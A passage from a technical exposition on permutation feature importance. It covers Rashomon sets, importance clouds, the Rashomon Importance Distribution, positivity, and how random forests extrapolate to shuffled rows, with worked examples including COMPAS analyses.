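$$\mathrm{PI}_j = 2\beta_j\Big(\mathrm{Cov}(Y, X_j) - \sum_{k \ne j} \beta_k\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_k, X_j)\Big).$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the coefficient of feature $j$. For $x_1$ the formula gives $2(1-w)(1-0.9w) = 2 - 2w - 1.8w + 1.8w^2$, and for $x_2$ it gives $1.8w^2$.

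| $w$ | Model | Excess risk | Importance of $x_1$ | Importance of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.316 | $1.316x_1 - 0.316x_2$ | 0.020 | 3.38 | 0.18 |
| −0.158 | $1.158x_1 - 0.158x_2$ | 0.005 | 2.65 | 0.045 |
| 0 | $x_1$ | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0.158 | $0.842x_1 + 0.158x_2$ | 0.005 | 1.44 | 0.045 |
| 0.316 | $0.684x_1 + 0.316x_2$ | 0.020 | 0.98 | 0.18 |

The importance of $x_1$ thus runs from 0.98 to 3.38 among models that are almost equally accurate. Letting the two coefficients vary independently changes these limits by no more than 0.01. The range is so wide because the correlation is high. At a correlation of 0.5, the same family of models and the same margin would give a range of only 1.60 to 2.44.

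Every model in the set still ranks $x_1$ first, giving it an importance of at least 0.98 and $x_2$ at most 0.18. A model ranks $x_2$ first only if $w$ is above 0.526, and the set would include such a model only if the margin were about 0.055 or more. This limits what follows from a theorem in *The Attribution Impossibility*, which states that standard learners can always produce two models that rank a pair of correlated features in opposite orders. Part of the argument is to swap a model's two inputs, which also swaps their importance scores. The swapped model is equally accurate only if the two features are interchangeable as predictors. Here, swapping the inputs of the true function gives the model $x_2$, whose excess risk of 0.2 is ten times the margin.

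### Finding the two ends of the range

With thousands of coefficients, nobody can trace the whole set by hand. Fisher and colleagues plot each model as a point, with its ordinary loss on the horizontal axis and its loss after shuffling on the vertical axis. The model's reliance is the slope of the line from the origin to that point. Minimising a weighted sum of the two losses over the whole class gives a straight boundary that no model can cross, and this boundary limits the slope. Searching over different weights tightens this limit near the chosen margin.

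This calculation is easy for linear regression, with or without a penalty on large coefficients, and manageable for kernel models with squared loss. Finding the lower end of the range often requires only ordinary model fitting on an enlarged, reweighted dataset. Finding the upper end can be much harder because it requires searching for models with a high loss after shuffling. Fisher and colleagues left the problem open for neural networks, since no method reliably minimizes even their ordinary loss. Analysts can still train many networks and record the lowest and highest reliance they find, but the true range may be wider.

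Fisher and colleagues used kernel models to study COMPAS, a proprietary tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They predicted its violence risk score for 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida, using 500 of them for training. They set the margin for the Rashomon set at 10% of the cross-validated loss. The reference model had a reliance of 1.09 on race and sex together, and 2.78 on age, prior offences and whether the charge was a felony. Across the Rashomon set, reliance ranged from 1.00 to 1.56 for the first group of variables and from 1.77 to 3.61 for the second.

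The ranges don't overlap, so the second group of features mattered more in every good model in the class. This conclusion applies to COMPAS only if, for each group of features, some good kernel model relies on that group as much as COMPAS relies on it or on unmeasured stand-ins for it. The data can't confirm this assumption.

### Importance clouds

Separate ranges don't show which scores can occur together. In the worked example, the ranges alone would allow a model with an importance of 2 for $x_1$ and 0.18 for $x_2$. No linear model in the Rashomon set has this combination, because the importance of $x_2$ reaches 0.18 only when that of $x_1$ is 0.98 or 3.38. A *variable importance cloud* keeps this information. Dong and Rudin compute a list of scores for each model in the set, one score per feature, and treat each list as a point in space. They plot the cloud for two features at a time.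 For linear models with uncorrelated features, the cloud is an ellipsoid aligned with the axes. When features are strongly correlated, it takes other shapes.

Dong and Rudin applied the method to 7,214 defendants from Broward County, predicting whether they would reoffend within two years. The news organisation ProPublica had fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS was biased. Dong and Rudin objected that another model might fit equally well without using race. They found good logistic regressions for reoffending that did not rely on race, and others that did not rely on age, gender or prior record.

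Reliance on prior record reached 1.13 in some models in the cloud, but was only between 1.025 and 1.075 in those that relied most on race (about 1.05). Along that edge of the cloud, a model that relied less on prior record had to rely more on race to stay equally accurate.

The ranking of features is clearer in other data. Dong and Rudin also predicted whether drivers would accept a coupon for a coffee shop. Reliance on whether the driver never drinks coffee ranged from 1.19 to 1.31, while reliance on the next feature, having no urgent destination, ranged from 1.06 to 1.16. Every good logistic regression therefore ranked coffee drinking first. An analyst who distrusted the survey's question about urgency could choose a model with a reliance of 1.06 on it instead of 1.10, but its loss would be 3% higher.

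### The Rashomon Importance Distribution

A Rashomon set computed from a sample can change greatly when the sample changes. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) drew 500 resamples from a simulated dataset with 124 rows and listed all the good decision trees for each. The number of good trees per resample ranged from ten to more than ten thousand. One feature's reliance, measured as a difference, ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 in one resample and from 0.33 to 0.36 in another, so an analyst would call the feature dispensable based on the first and essential based on the second.

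The Rashomon Importance Distribution (RID) adds this resampling to the calculation:

1. Draw a new dataset of the same size from the original rows, with replacement.
2. Find the Rashomon set for the new dataset.
3. Compute the feature's importance in every model in the set, and record the share of models at or below each importance value $k$.
4. Repeat many times and average the shares.

In symbols, with $\mathcal S_b$ as the Rashomon set for resample $b$ and $\phi_j(f)$ as the importance of feature $j$ in model $f$ on that resample,

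$$\mathrm{RID}_j(k) = \mathbb{E}_b\left[\frac{\text{number of models in } \mathcal S_b \text{ with } \phi_j(f) \le k}{\text{number of models in } \mathcal S_b}\right].$$

The result is a full distribution, so analysts can read a median or an interval from it. With 738 resamples, the estimate at any chosen $k$ is within 0.05 of its limit with 95% confidence.

Donnelly and colleagues tested RID on four simulated classification problems with known formulas, using small decision trees. RID separated all the relevant features from the irrelevant ones, but so did four other methods, including ordinary permutation importance for random forests. A harder test compared the methods' intervals with the importance of each feature in the true function, calculated on 500 new datasets. RID's intervals, based on a single training dataset, contained 95% of these values. Each of the other methods in this test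 missed almost all the values for at least one feature.

A third experiment repeated the analysis on 50 independent datasets per problem and measured how much the intervals overlapped, with 1 meaning identical intervals. On the problems with noise, RID had a median overlap of 0.69, while model class reliance and importance clouds stayed below 0.55.

Donnelly and colleagues then looked for genes that predict high levels of HIV RNA in infected cells. The top gene, LINC00486, had a 78.4% probability of positive importance, yet its model class reliance range included zero in 96.2% of resamples. Both results can hold because a few good trees that don't use the gene are enough to bring the range down to zero, even if most good trees use it.

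The probability also depends on how the method counts models. Every tree in a Rashomon set has equal weight, so a feature that appears in many slight variants of one tree gets more weight than a feature that appears in a single, different tree. For classes with infinitely many models, RID replaces the count with a volume in the space of coefficients, and rewriting the same models with different coefficients changes that volume.

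### Larger and richer model classes

RID needs the whole Rashomon set, and the time and memory required to compute it have fallen quickly for decision trees. In *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026), on a dataset with 5,000 rows and 472 columns, PRAXIS needed about 1/800 of the time and 1/60 of the memory of SORTeD, a program from the previous year. Earlier exact methods required analysts to convert numerical features into yes/no columns such as "older than 40", which either restricted the possible splits or greatly increased the work. *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) gives the first algorithm that lists the full set exactly while using the natural order of numerical features.

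Analysts may not need every good tree to rank features. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) ranks features by how much the best trees worsen when a feature is unavailable, and compares rankings from sets of different sizes. It measures agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. On a bank dataset, the ranking from the single best tree had a $\tau$ of −0.22 with the ranking from 10,000 trees, while the ranking from the best 100 trees had a $\tau$ of 0.64. On a diabetes dataset, the ranking from the single best tree already had a $\tau$ of 0.71.

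Other researchers collect many good models without claiming to have found them all. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) saves the 1,000 best models from a search over logistic regressions with few non-zero coefficients. In a simulation with 1,000 strongly correlated features, some models in this pool used plausible features that the single best model left out.

In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 neural network classifiers, changing one source of randomness at a time. Changing the starting weights often left fewer networks within the margin than changing the order of the training data, but the predictions of those that remained differed more. On tabular data, their most important features also generally varied more from network to network than in the other pools. The number of good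 models is therefore a poor guide to how much their importance scores differ.

Most of this progress concerns classification. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) extends the approach to a type of image classifier and notes that the earlier algorithms for trees, additive models and risk scores all handle yes/no outcomes in tabular data. For regression, the calculations still mainly use linear and kernel models. Donnelly and colleagues also cite a method by Smith and colleagues for random forests.

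### What the margin and the class decide

No rule determines how large the margin should be. In the worked example, the width of the range grows with the square root of the margin, so halving the width requires a margin a quarter as large. On a credit dataset where the best tree had an accuracy of 71%, Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2025) found in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* that every near-optimal tree relied on an external credit score. But when they widened the margin to include trees with an accuracy of 68%, the lower end of the range reached zero.

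They argue for these wider margins because important features may be missing from the data. They also show that a Rashomon set from a sample can omit models that belong in it. In simulations based on four real datasets, uncorrected sets left out necessary models at every sample size from 100 to 500,000. More data did not solve the problem because the software adds a penalty for large trees to the loss, so some good trees exceed the limit.

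Their correction widens the margin by the largest possible penalty plus a term for sampling error. For yes/no predictions, this term is $\sqrt{\ln(C/\delta)/(2n)}$, where $C$ is an upper limit on the number of good models and $\delta$ is the accepted probability of missing one. With 1,000 rows, 10,000 good trees and $\delta = 0.1$, the term adds 7.6 percentage points of error to the margin. Many mediocre trees would then enter the set and widen the range of importance.

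A class of models that can't represent the true function can give a range that is both narrow and wrong. In the earlier parabola example, the formula for linear models gives $x$ a permutation importance of zero in every straight line, not only the best-fitting one, so the range is zero to zero at any margin.

Fisher and colleagues studied milder cases by adding increasing amounts of curvature to a linear function of two features. With moderate curvature, their model class reliance intervals for linear models still contained the true function's reliance, while intervals from refitting a single model were already failing. With more curvature, both methods failed. Larger samples generally made the errors worse, because the intervals narrowed around a wrong value. The model class reliance intervals were more robust, but they were typically two to four times as wide as those from refitting.

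The class can also affect the result in less obvious ways. In the COMPAS study, the upper limit of 3.61 was the highest reliance that any kernel model in the class could have, whatever its accuracy. This limit came from a cap on the models' complexity, and Fisher and colleagues warn that COMPAS itself could exceed it. In Dong and Rudin's data on reoffending, gender was the least important of the four plotted features for logistic regressions, but it was more important than age for decision trees. To compare a forest with a linear model, an analyst needs a class that contains both. Fisher and colleagues' definition allows such mixed classes, but the calculation has to cover every part of the class.

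Ranges of permutation importance have the faults of shuffling too, because a small margin on real rows hardly constrains predictions on shuffled ones. Suppose $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$. Every model $(1-w)x_1 + wx_2$ then predicts perfectly apart from the noise, so it belongs to the Rashomon set even with a margin of zero. Its permutation importance is $2(1-w)^2$ for $x_1$ and $2w^2$ for $x_2$, and each can take any value from zero to infinity. RID has the same problem when it uses permutation importance, because its link to the true function assumes that models with similar losses also have similar importance scores.

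Fisher and colleagues also define a conditional version of their range, which avoids impossible combinations but is harder to estimate. In the worked example with a correlation of 0.9, the conditional importance of $x_1$ is $0.38(1-w)$, which ranges from 0.26 to 0.50 across the models within the margin of 0.02. The conditional importance of $x_2$ is zero in every model, because $x_2$ adds no information about the outcome once $x_1$ is known. The intrinsic importance of $x_1$, which is the increase in risk when the best predictor has only $x_2$, is 0.19. This is below both the conditional range and the permutation range of 0.98 to 3.38.

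## Where permutation sends the model, and what the score then measures

Two models can make nearly the same predictions on real rows but very different ones on shuffled rows. This is one reason permutation importance varied so widely within the Rashomon sets. How much this matters depends on how many shuffled rows lie away from the data, and on what the score would measure if the model's predictions for those rows were correct.

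### Pairings that the data do not contain

A random shuffle gives each row the value of feature $j$ from a random row. In a dataset with $n$ rows, there are $n^2$ ways to pair one row's value of feature $j$ with any row's remaining features, and the shuffle makes all of them equally likely. The real data contain only $n$ of these pairings. On average, one row per shuffle keeps its own value, regardless of $n$. For the five flats, shuffling draws from 25 combinations of rooms and radiators.

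Giving every pairing the same weight turns the joint distribution into the product $P(X_j)\,P(X_{-j})$. The outcome stays with the other features, so feature $j$ also loses its connection to the outcome. Wolock, Gilbert and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing variable importance in survival analysis using machine learning*, note that the product is itself a valid distribution. It describes a second population, in which feature $j$ has the same distribution as before but is unrelated to everything else. Permutation importance is the model's loss in that population minus its loss in the real one.

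Two Gaussian features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$ show how far apart the two populations can be. On real rows, the best prediction of $x_1$ from $x_2$ is $\rho x_2$, and $x_1$ scatters around it with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, the *conditional standard deviation*. After the shuffle, the new value $x_1'$ is independent of $x_2$, so the gap $x_1' - \rho x_2$ has variance $1 + \rho^2$. The share of shuffled points more than $k$ conditional standard deviations from the prediction is therefore

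$$2\left[1 - \Phi\left(k\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho^2}{1+\rho^2}}\right)\right],$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $z$.

| Correlation | Conditional standard deviation | Shuffled points beyond 2 | Shuffled points beyond 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 4.6% | 0.00006% |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 12% | 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 52% | 11% |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 84% | 62% |

The first row also describes the real data at any correlation. Of the real points, 4.6% lie beyond two conditional standard deviations and fewer than one in a million beyond five. At a correlation of 0.9, more than half of the shuffled points are further out than 95% of the real ones.

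With more than two features, the same formula holds with $\rho^2$ replaced by the share of the feature's variance that all the others explain together. This share can be large even when no pairwise correlation is. In one simulation in *Marginal and Conditional Importance Measures from Machine Learning Models* (Khan, Saarela and Kustra, 2025), a feature is a weighted sum of five others plus a little noise. None of the five has a correlation with it above 0.5 in absolute value, but together they explain 93% of its variance. If all the features were Gaussian, 70% of the shuffled points would lie more than two conditional standard deviations from the conditional mean.

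### Impossible points and rare points

Gaussian features can in principle take any combination of values, so the far-out points in the table are all rare but not impossible. In other data, some combinations cannot occur. Mase and colleagues give as examples a patient whose systolic blood pressure is below the diastolic, and a person who lives in both Idaho and Los Angeles County. A neighbourhood with many large lots and a lot of crime, by contrast, is only improbable. Hooker and colleagues point out that shuffling pregnancy status in a model that also includes gender makes the model predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

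Researchers in causal inference make a similar distinction. To estimate a treatment's effect, they usually assume *positivity*, which means that every kind of person has some chance of receiving the treatment and some chance of going without it. In *Positivity*, Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022) separate deterministic violations, where some kinds of people could never have received the treatment (or never have gone without it), from stochastic ones, where the sample happens to include no treated (or no untreated) people of some kind.

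Their example is a sample in which all 15 people with a certain pair of characteristics received the treatment. These data fit a population in which such people always receive it, but also one in which 1% of them do not. Fifteen such people drawn from the second population would all be treated 86% of the time ($0.99^{15}$), so the sample is hardly any evidence for one population over the other, and choosing between them requires knowing why the sample has no untreated people with those characteristics.

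### What the score measures when the model is right

Suppose that the fitted model is the best possible predictor $f^*$, and that $f^*$ has a value at every shuffled point. The outcome is $f^*(X)$ plus noise $e$ that averages zero at every $x$. Let $X^{\pi}$ be the row after the shuffle. The squared loss on it is $(e + f^*(X) - f^*(X^{\pi}))^2$. The cross term averages zero, because the replacement value is unrelated to the noise. Subtracting the loss on real rows, $\mathbb{E}[e^2]$, leaves

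$$\mathrm{PI}_j(f^*) = \mathbb{E}\big[(f^*(X) - f^*(X^{\pi}))^2\big].$$

Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, prove that the permutation importance of a random forest approaches this value as the sample size grows, under conditions that include a strong assumption about the features' distribution. Conditional importance has the same form, but uses a draw from the conditional distribution instead of the shuffled value.

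For a linear function, the two predictions differ by $\beta_j$ times the difference between the old and the new value of the feature. The squared difference between two independent draws from one distribution averages twice that distribution's variance, so

$$\mathrm{PI}_j = 2\beta_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_j), \qquad \mathrm{CI}_j = 2\beta_j^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(X_j \mid X_{-j})\big].$$

In the earlier example, where $y = x_1 + \text{noise}$ and the features have variance 1, the permutation importance of $x_1$ is 2 at every correlation $\rho$. Its conditional importance is $2(1-\rho^2)$, which is 1.5 at a correlation of 0.5, 0.38 at 0.9 and 0.04 at 0.99.

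Hooker and colleagues give the exact increase in loss for a least-squares fit. Averaged over all shuffles, the total loss on the training rows rises by $2\hat\beta_j^2$ times the feature's sum of squared deviations from its mean. The formula needs residuals that are uncorrelated with the feature, which least squares guarantees. Other linear models can deviate from it slightly. For example, the model $0.684x_1 + 0.316x_2$ from the Rashomon set had a score of 0.98 for $x_1$, while $2 \times 0.684^2$ is 0.94.

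If the function is a sum of separate terms, one for each feature, the permutation importance of feature $j$ is twice the variance of its own term, so correlation with other features doesn't affect it. Correlation can also leave the marginal target unchanged when the function isn't such a sum. In the simulations by Khan and colleagues, one feature has a slope of +2 or −2 depending on a yes/no feature, and its true score is 8.00 whether it is independent of the other features or strongly correlated with them.

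The conditional target comes from sensitivity analysis, the study of how uncertain inputs make a system's output uncertain. Researchers in that field use the *total Sobol index*,

$$\mathrm{ST}_j = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f^*(X) \mid X_{-j})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)},$$

which is the share of the outcome's variance that feature $j$ explains and the other features cannot. The numerator is the intrinsic importance $\psi_j$ under squared loss, because the best predictor without feature $j$ is the average of $f^*$ given the other features, and this average misses exactly that conditional variance. Borgonovo and colleagues show that the conditional importance of a perfect predictor is twice the numerator. That is why the example with a correlation of 0.9 had a conditional importance of 0.38 and an intrinsic importance of 0.19.

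The factor of two appears because the random replacement value adds scatter. Averaging the predictions over many replacement values before computing the loss removes the factor. Hooker and colleagues define their population target for permutation importance this way, so for a linear function with standardised features they obtain $\beta_j^2$ instead of $2\beta_j^2$. Bénard and colleagues found three versions of permutation importance in popular random forest packages. One of them shuffles separately for each tree and averages the trees' predictions before computing the error. For additive functions, it converges to half the value of the other two.

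How much of a permutation score is intrinsic importance? For given values of the other features, the predictions before and after the shuffle are independent of each other, so Bénard and colleagues can split the score into three positive parts:

$$\mathrm{PI}_j(f^*) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f^*(X) \mid X_{-j})\big]}_{\psi_j} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f^*(X^{\pi}) \mid X_{-j})\big]}_{\text{same, after the shuffle}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{E}[f^*(X) \mid X_{-j}] - \mathbb{E}[f^*(X^{\pi}) \mid X_{-j}])^2\big]}_{\text{shift in the average prediction}}.$$

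In the linear example with a correlation of 0.9, the score of 2 for $x_1$ is the sum of three parts: 0.19, 1 and 0.81. Only the 0.19, less than a tenth of the score, is predictive value that $x_1$ adds to $x_2$.

Bénard and colleagues still see some value in the rest, depending on the goal. The second part can be large for a feature that nearly duplicates others, so it is misleading for someone who wants a small set of features that predicts well. The total is quite relevant for ranking every influential feature when the function is additive. They see no clear interpretation of the third part, which grows with the dependence between features and can grow further when features interact.

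### Why the data do not determine the score

So far we have assumed that $f^*$ has a value at every shuffled point. But $f^*(x)$ is the average outcome among cases with features $x$, so it is undefined where no such cases can occur. If shuffling produces such points, calculating permutation importance requires filling in values for $f^*$ there.

The exact copies from the discussion of Rashomon sets show the consequences. There, $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, and $y = x_1 + \text{noise}$. Let both features have variance $\sigma^2$, and write the equally accurate models as

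$$f_c(x_1, x_2) = (1+c)x_1 - c\,x_2 = x_1 + c(x_1 - x_2).$$

The last term is zero on every row that can occur, whatever the value of $c$, so no amount of data can distinguish between these models.

By the formula for linear functions, the permutation importance is $2(1+c)^2\sigma^2$ for $x_1$ and $2c^2\sigma^2$ for $x_2$.

| $c$ | Model | Importance of $x_1$ | Importance of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
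| 0 | $x_1$ | $2\sigma^2$ | 0 |
| −0.5 | $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$ | $0.5\sigma^2$ | $0.5\sigma^2$ |
| −1 | $x_2$ | 0 | $2\sigma^2$ |
| 10 | $11x_1 - 10x_2$ | $242\sigma^2$ | $200\sigma^2$ |

Either feature can rank first, and neither score has an upper limit. The intrinsic importance of each feature is zero, because the other can replace it perfectly. Conditional importance is also zero for every $c$, since a draw of $x_1$ given $x_2$ always equals $x_2$.

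The two permutation scores sum to at least $\sigma^2$ for any model that predicts $x_1$ on the real rows. At a shuffled point $(u, v)$, one score uses the prediction's squared error from $u$ and the other uses its squared error from $v$. The sum of these errors is smallest when the prediction is the midpoint, where it equals $(u-v)^2/2$, which averages $\sigma^2$. So at least one of the two copies gets a positive score, whatever the learner does away from the data. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) makes the related point that the permutation importance of a redundant feature need not vanish as its correlation with another feature approaches 1.

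Permuting features can create impossible combinations even when the correlations between the features are low. Mase and colleagues give an example with three yes/no features where seven of the eight combinations are equally common and $(1, 1, 0)$ never occurs. The correlation between any two of these features is only about 0.17 in size. The function $x_1x_2(1-x_3)$ is 1 at the missing combination and 0 everywhere else, so adding $c$ times this function to a model doesn't change its predictions on real data.

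Shuffling any one of the three features produces the missing combination in 3 of 49 cases, or about 6%. If the outcome is pure noise, the model $c\,x_1x_2(1-x_3)$ is as accurate as any model can be, and each feature gets a permutation importance of $3c^2/49$. That is 6.1 for $c = 10$ and 612 for $c = 100$.

In practice, the learner determines $c$ through what its training procedure does where it has no data. Forests, neural networks and kernel regression behave quite differently there.

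### Support positivity

Paillard and colleagues needed a density assumption, which they call *support positivity*, to estimate permutation importance consistently. This assumption comes from Bénard and colleagues, who assume that every feature lies between 0 and 1 and that the joint density is between two positive constants everywhere on the unit cube.

The proof that accuracy on real rows then carries over to shuffled rows is short. The shuffled rows have a density of at most $b^2$ (a product of two densities that are each at most $b$), and the real rows have a density of at least $a$. No region can therefore be more than $b^2/a$ times as common after the shuffle as before it, which gives

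$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X^{\pi}) - f^*(X^{\pi}))^2\big] \le \frac{b^2}{a}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X) - f^*(X))^2\big].$$

If the error on real rows shrinks to zero as the data grow, so does the error on shuffled rows, and the score approaches $\mathrm{PI}_j(f^*)$. Bénard and colleagues warn that without the condition, the forest's predictions on shuffled rows and the score may never become correct.

The guarantee limits how dependent the features can be. Suppose two features are each uniform between 0 and 1 and their joint density is at least $a$. The population is then a mixture in which a share $a$ of the rows has independent features. The features can be dependent only in the remaining rows, so their correlation can't exceed $1 - a$. A correlation of 0.9 therefore requires $a$ to be at most 0.1, and the guaranteed upper limit on the error for shuffled rows is then at least ten times the error on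 real rows. At a correlation of 0.99 the factor is at least 100, and for exact copies there is no guarantee.

Strictly speaking, even mild dependence can violate support positivity. A Gaussian copula gives features a chosen correlation while keeping each feature's distribution, and at any positive correlation its density falls to zero in two corners of the square. At a correlation of 0.1 this hardly matters, because so few shuffled points land in the sparse parts of those corners. Support positivity is sufficient for a consistent estimate, so a dataset that violates it may still give a reasonable score.

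More features make the condition harder to meet. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) derives limits on how much the average characteristics of treated and untreated people can differ under a strict form of positivity in causal inference. These limits tighten as the number of characteristics grows. The same reasoning applies to permutation importance for a yes/no feature, because shuffling makes the model predict for rows with a "yes" as if they had a "no".

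### What more data can change

More data helps with rare combinations. In linear regression, the sampling variance of a coefficient is proportional to $1/(n(1-\rho^2))$, so two features with correlation $\rho$ need $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as many rows as two uncorrelated ones for the same precision. They need about 5 times as many at a correlation of 0.9, 50 times at 0.99 and 500 times at 0.999. At a correlation of exactly 1, no number of rows is enough, which is the case where $c$ is undetermined.

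Linear regression is less affected because it assumes that a slope is the same everywhere. A flexible learner without this assumption needs training rows in the region where it predicts. With two Gaussian features at a correlation of 0.9, about one shuffled point in 40 has $x_1$ above 1 and $x_2$ below −1, but fewer than one real row in six million does. A dataset with 2,000 rows would produce about 50 such points per shuffle and almost certainly contain no real row like them. A large enough dataset would in theory cover this region, but collecting one is impractical.

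A simulation by Wolock and colleagues suggests that this affects rankings at ordinary sample sizes. They predicted survival times from four features, one of which had no effect of its own but was correlated, at up to 0.9, with the strongest predictor. When the correlation was zero, permutation importance ranked the irrelevant feature last more often as the sample grew from 500 to 3,000 rows. When it was 0.9, permutation importance did not appear to improve with larger samples, but importance based on leaving the feature out did.

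Zivich and colleagues add that with continuous features, such as age or body mass index, a larger sample alone does not fill the gaps, because exact combinations hardly ever recur. An analyst has to use a statistical model that draws on similar cases, and the estimate then depends on that model's assumptions. In their sample with 15 treated people and no untreated ones, a random forest with at least ten rows in each leaf gave a usable estimate of the chance of treatment. With a minimum of five rows, the forest could estimate the chance of going untreated as zero, and the effect estimate then required a division by zero.

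For impossible combinations, they describe three options: to restrict the population to cases where the combination exists, to estimate a different quantity, such as conditional importance or LOCO, or to rely on an assumption about the form of the function. Anyone who reports permutation importance as a fact about the data is relying on such an assumption, usually one that came with the learner rather than one chosen deliberately.

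## What forests, neural networks and kernel regression predict away from the data

A single shuffled row is enough to show how differently learners predict where there is no data. Suppose $x_1$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and $x_2$ is $x_1$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, which gives the two features a correlation of about 0.985. The outcome is $x_1$ plus independent noise with the same standard deviation, so $x_2$ has no effect of its own. Each learner trains on 200 such rows, all close to the diagonal of the unit square.

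If the shuffle replaces $x_2$ with 0.9 in a row near (0.1, 0.1), the correct prediction is still 0.1. The row's outcome is also still about 0.1, so any other prediction raises the loss. A prediction of 0.5 adds about $0.4^2 = 0.16$. The permutation importance of $x_2$ is the average of these increases over all rows and shuffles, so it would be zero for a model that extrapolated correctly.

Both 0.1 and 0.9 are ordinary values here, and only their combination is new. Much of the research on extrapolation concerns features that go beyond their largest or smallest training values. Shuffling a feature among the training rows never produces such values, so those findings apply only partly here.

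The calculations below assume that the data lie exactly on the diagonal and that the learner predicts correctly there, unless a paragraph mentions scatter or noise.

### Forests average outcomes from both ends of the data

A regression tree predicts the mean outcome of the training rows in the leaf that contains the query. With $L(x)$ as the set of those rows and $|L(x)|$ as their number,

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,y_i, \qquad w_i = \begin{cases} 1/|L(x)| & \text{if row } i \text{ is in } L(x),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

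A forest averages the weights over its trees. The averaged weights are never negative and always sum to 1, so a forest can't predict anything above the largest training outcome or below the smallest. Its predictions are constant beyond the edge of the data. Shen and Meinshausen (2023) point out in *Engression* that this can be desirable in some applications.

No training row lies near (0.1, 0.9), so the leaf that contains this point must stretch all the way to the diagonal. A tree that splits only on $x_1$ groups the query with rows where $x_1$ is about 0.1, and predicts 0.1. A tree that splits only on $x_2$ groups it with rows where $x_2$ is about 0.9, and predicts 0.9. The two trees are almost equally accurate on real rows. If 30% of the trees follow $x_2$, the forest predicts

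$$0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.34.$$

At any other shuffled point $(u, v)$, this forest predicts $0.7u + 0.3v$. The squared difference between two independent uniform values averages 1/6, so the permutation importance of $x_2$ is $0.3^2/6 = 0.015$, or 18% of the outcome's variance. The score for $x_1$ is $0.7^2/6 = 0.082$, about half of its score under the true function, 0.167.

Real trees usually mix the two kinds of split. If every split halves its cell and uses $x_2$ with a probability of 0.3, the average prediction at the query is about 0.32, still close to 0.34. But individual trees now predict values all along the diagonal, because a tree that splits first on $x_1$ and later on $x_2$ sends the query to rows in the middle.

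Lin and Jeon (2006), in *Random forests and adaptive nearest neighbors*, introduced the idea of a *potential nearest neighbour*, a training row that some tree could put in the same small leaf as the query. If each leaf holds one row, a training row qualifies when the rectangle with that row and the query at opposite corners contains no other training row. *A Random Forest Guided Tour* (2015) describes the prediction of a forest whose trees train on all the rows, without resampling, as a weighted average over these neighbours. Nobody has worked out the weights for Breiman's original algorithm.

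The only potential nearest neighbours of a query on the diagonal, such as (0.1, 0.1), are the next rows on either side, because a rectangle that reaches further contains the rows in between. For the shuffled point (0.1, 0.9), the rectangle to a row at $(t, t)$ runs from 0.1 to $t$ in one direction and from $t$ to 0.9 in the other, so it contains no other point of the diagonal. Every row between 0.1 and 0.9, about 80% of the data, is therefore a potential nearest neighbour.

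The number of trees that follow $x_2$ depends on the data and the forest's settings. *Asymptotic Distributions and Rates of Convergence for Random Forests via Generalized U-statistics* (2019) notes that trees may put most of their weight on neighbours that are close in the directions that explain the outcome. If the data were more scattered around the diagonal, splits on $x_1$ would separate the outcomes visibly better than splits on $x_2$, and the 30% share would fall. Offering each split only one randomly chosen feature counteracts this, because about half of the forest's splits then use $x_2$ regardless of the data.

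The score also depends on whether the software computes the loss for the forest as a whole or for each tree. At the query, 30% of the trees are off by 0.8 and the others are correct, so the mean squared error is 0.058 for the forest as a whole but 0.19 when computed for each tree and averaged. Computing the loss for each tree raises the score for $x_2$ from 0.015 to $0.3/6 = 0.05$.

Tree-by-tree scoring can inflate the importance of both features at once. Suppose the outcome is $x_1 + x_2$, and half of the trees use only $x_1$ while the other half use only $x_2$. Each tree then predicts either $2u$ or $2v$, and the forest predicts $u + v$, which is correct everywhere. Scoring the forest as a whole gives each feature the correct importance of 1/6, but scoring it tree by tree gives each feature 1/3. Hooker and colleagues offer another reason why two correlated features with equal effects can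 both score too high. The two features carry a strong joint signal, so trees make more of their splits on one or the other.

### The two-feature experiment

Hooker and colleagues ran a simulation very similar to the worked query. They drew 200 points with both features uniform between 0 and 1, linked by a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.9. The outcome was $x_1$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, so the signal's variance was about 33 times the noise variance. They repeated the simulation 100 times and averaged the fitted forests.

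They then drew the average forest's contours, the lines along which its prediction stays the same. The true function's contours are vertical because only $x_1$ matters. The forest's contours were roughly vertical where there were data, but tilted towards the diagonal elsewhere. Shuffling $x_2$ to measure its importance spread the points over the whole square, so many fell where the contours tilted. There, changing only $x_2$ changes the prediction, which gives $x_2$ a positive score.

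A plot of the leaf boundaries in ten trees showed why. In the two empty corners, each tree's leaves extended either horizontally or vertically from the data, so each tree predicted a local average from one end of the diagonal or the other. The results were averaged over 100 simulations, so they reflect a bias of the learner rather than an unlucky sample. Growing more trees on the same data would not remove this bias.

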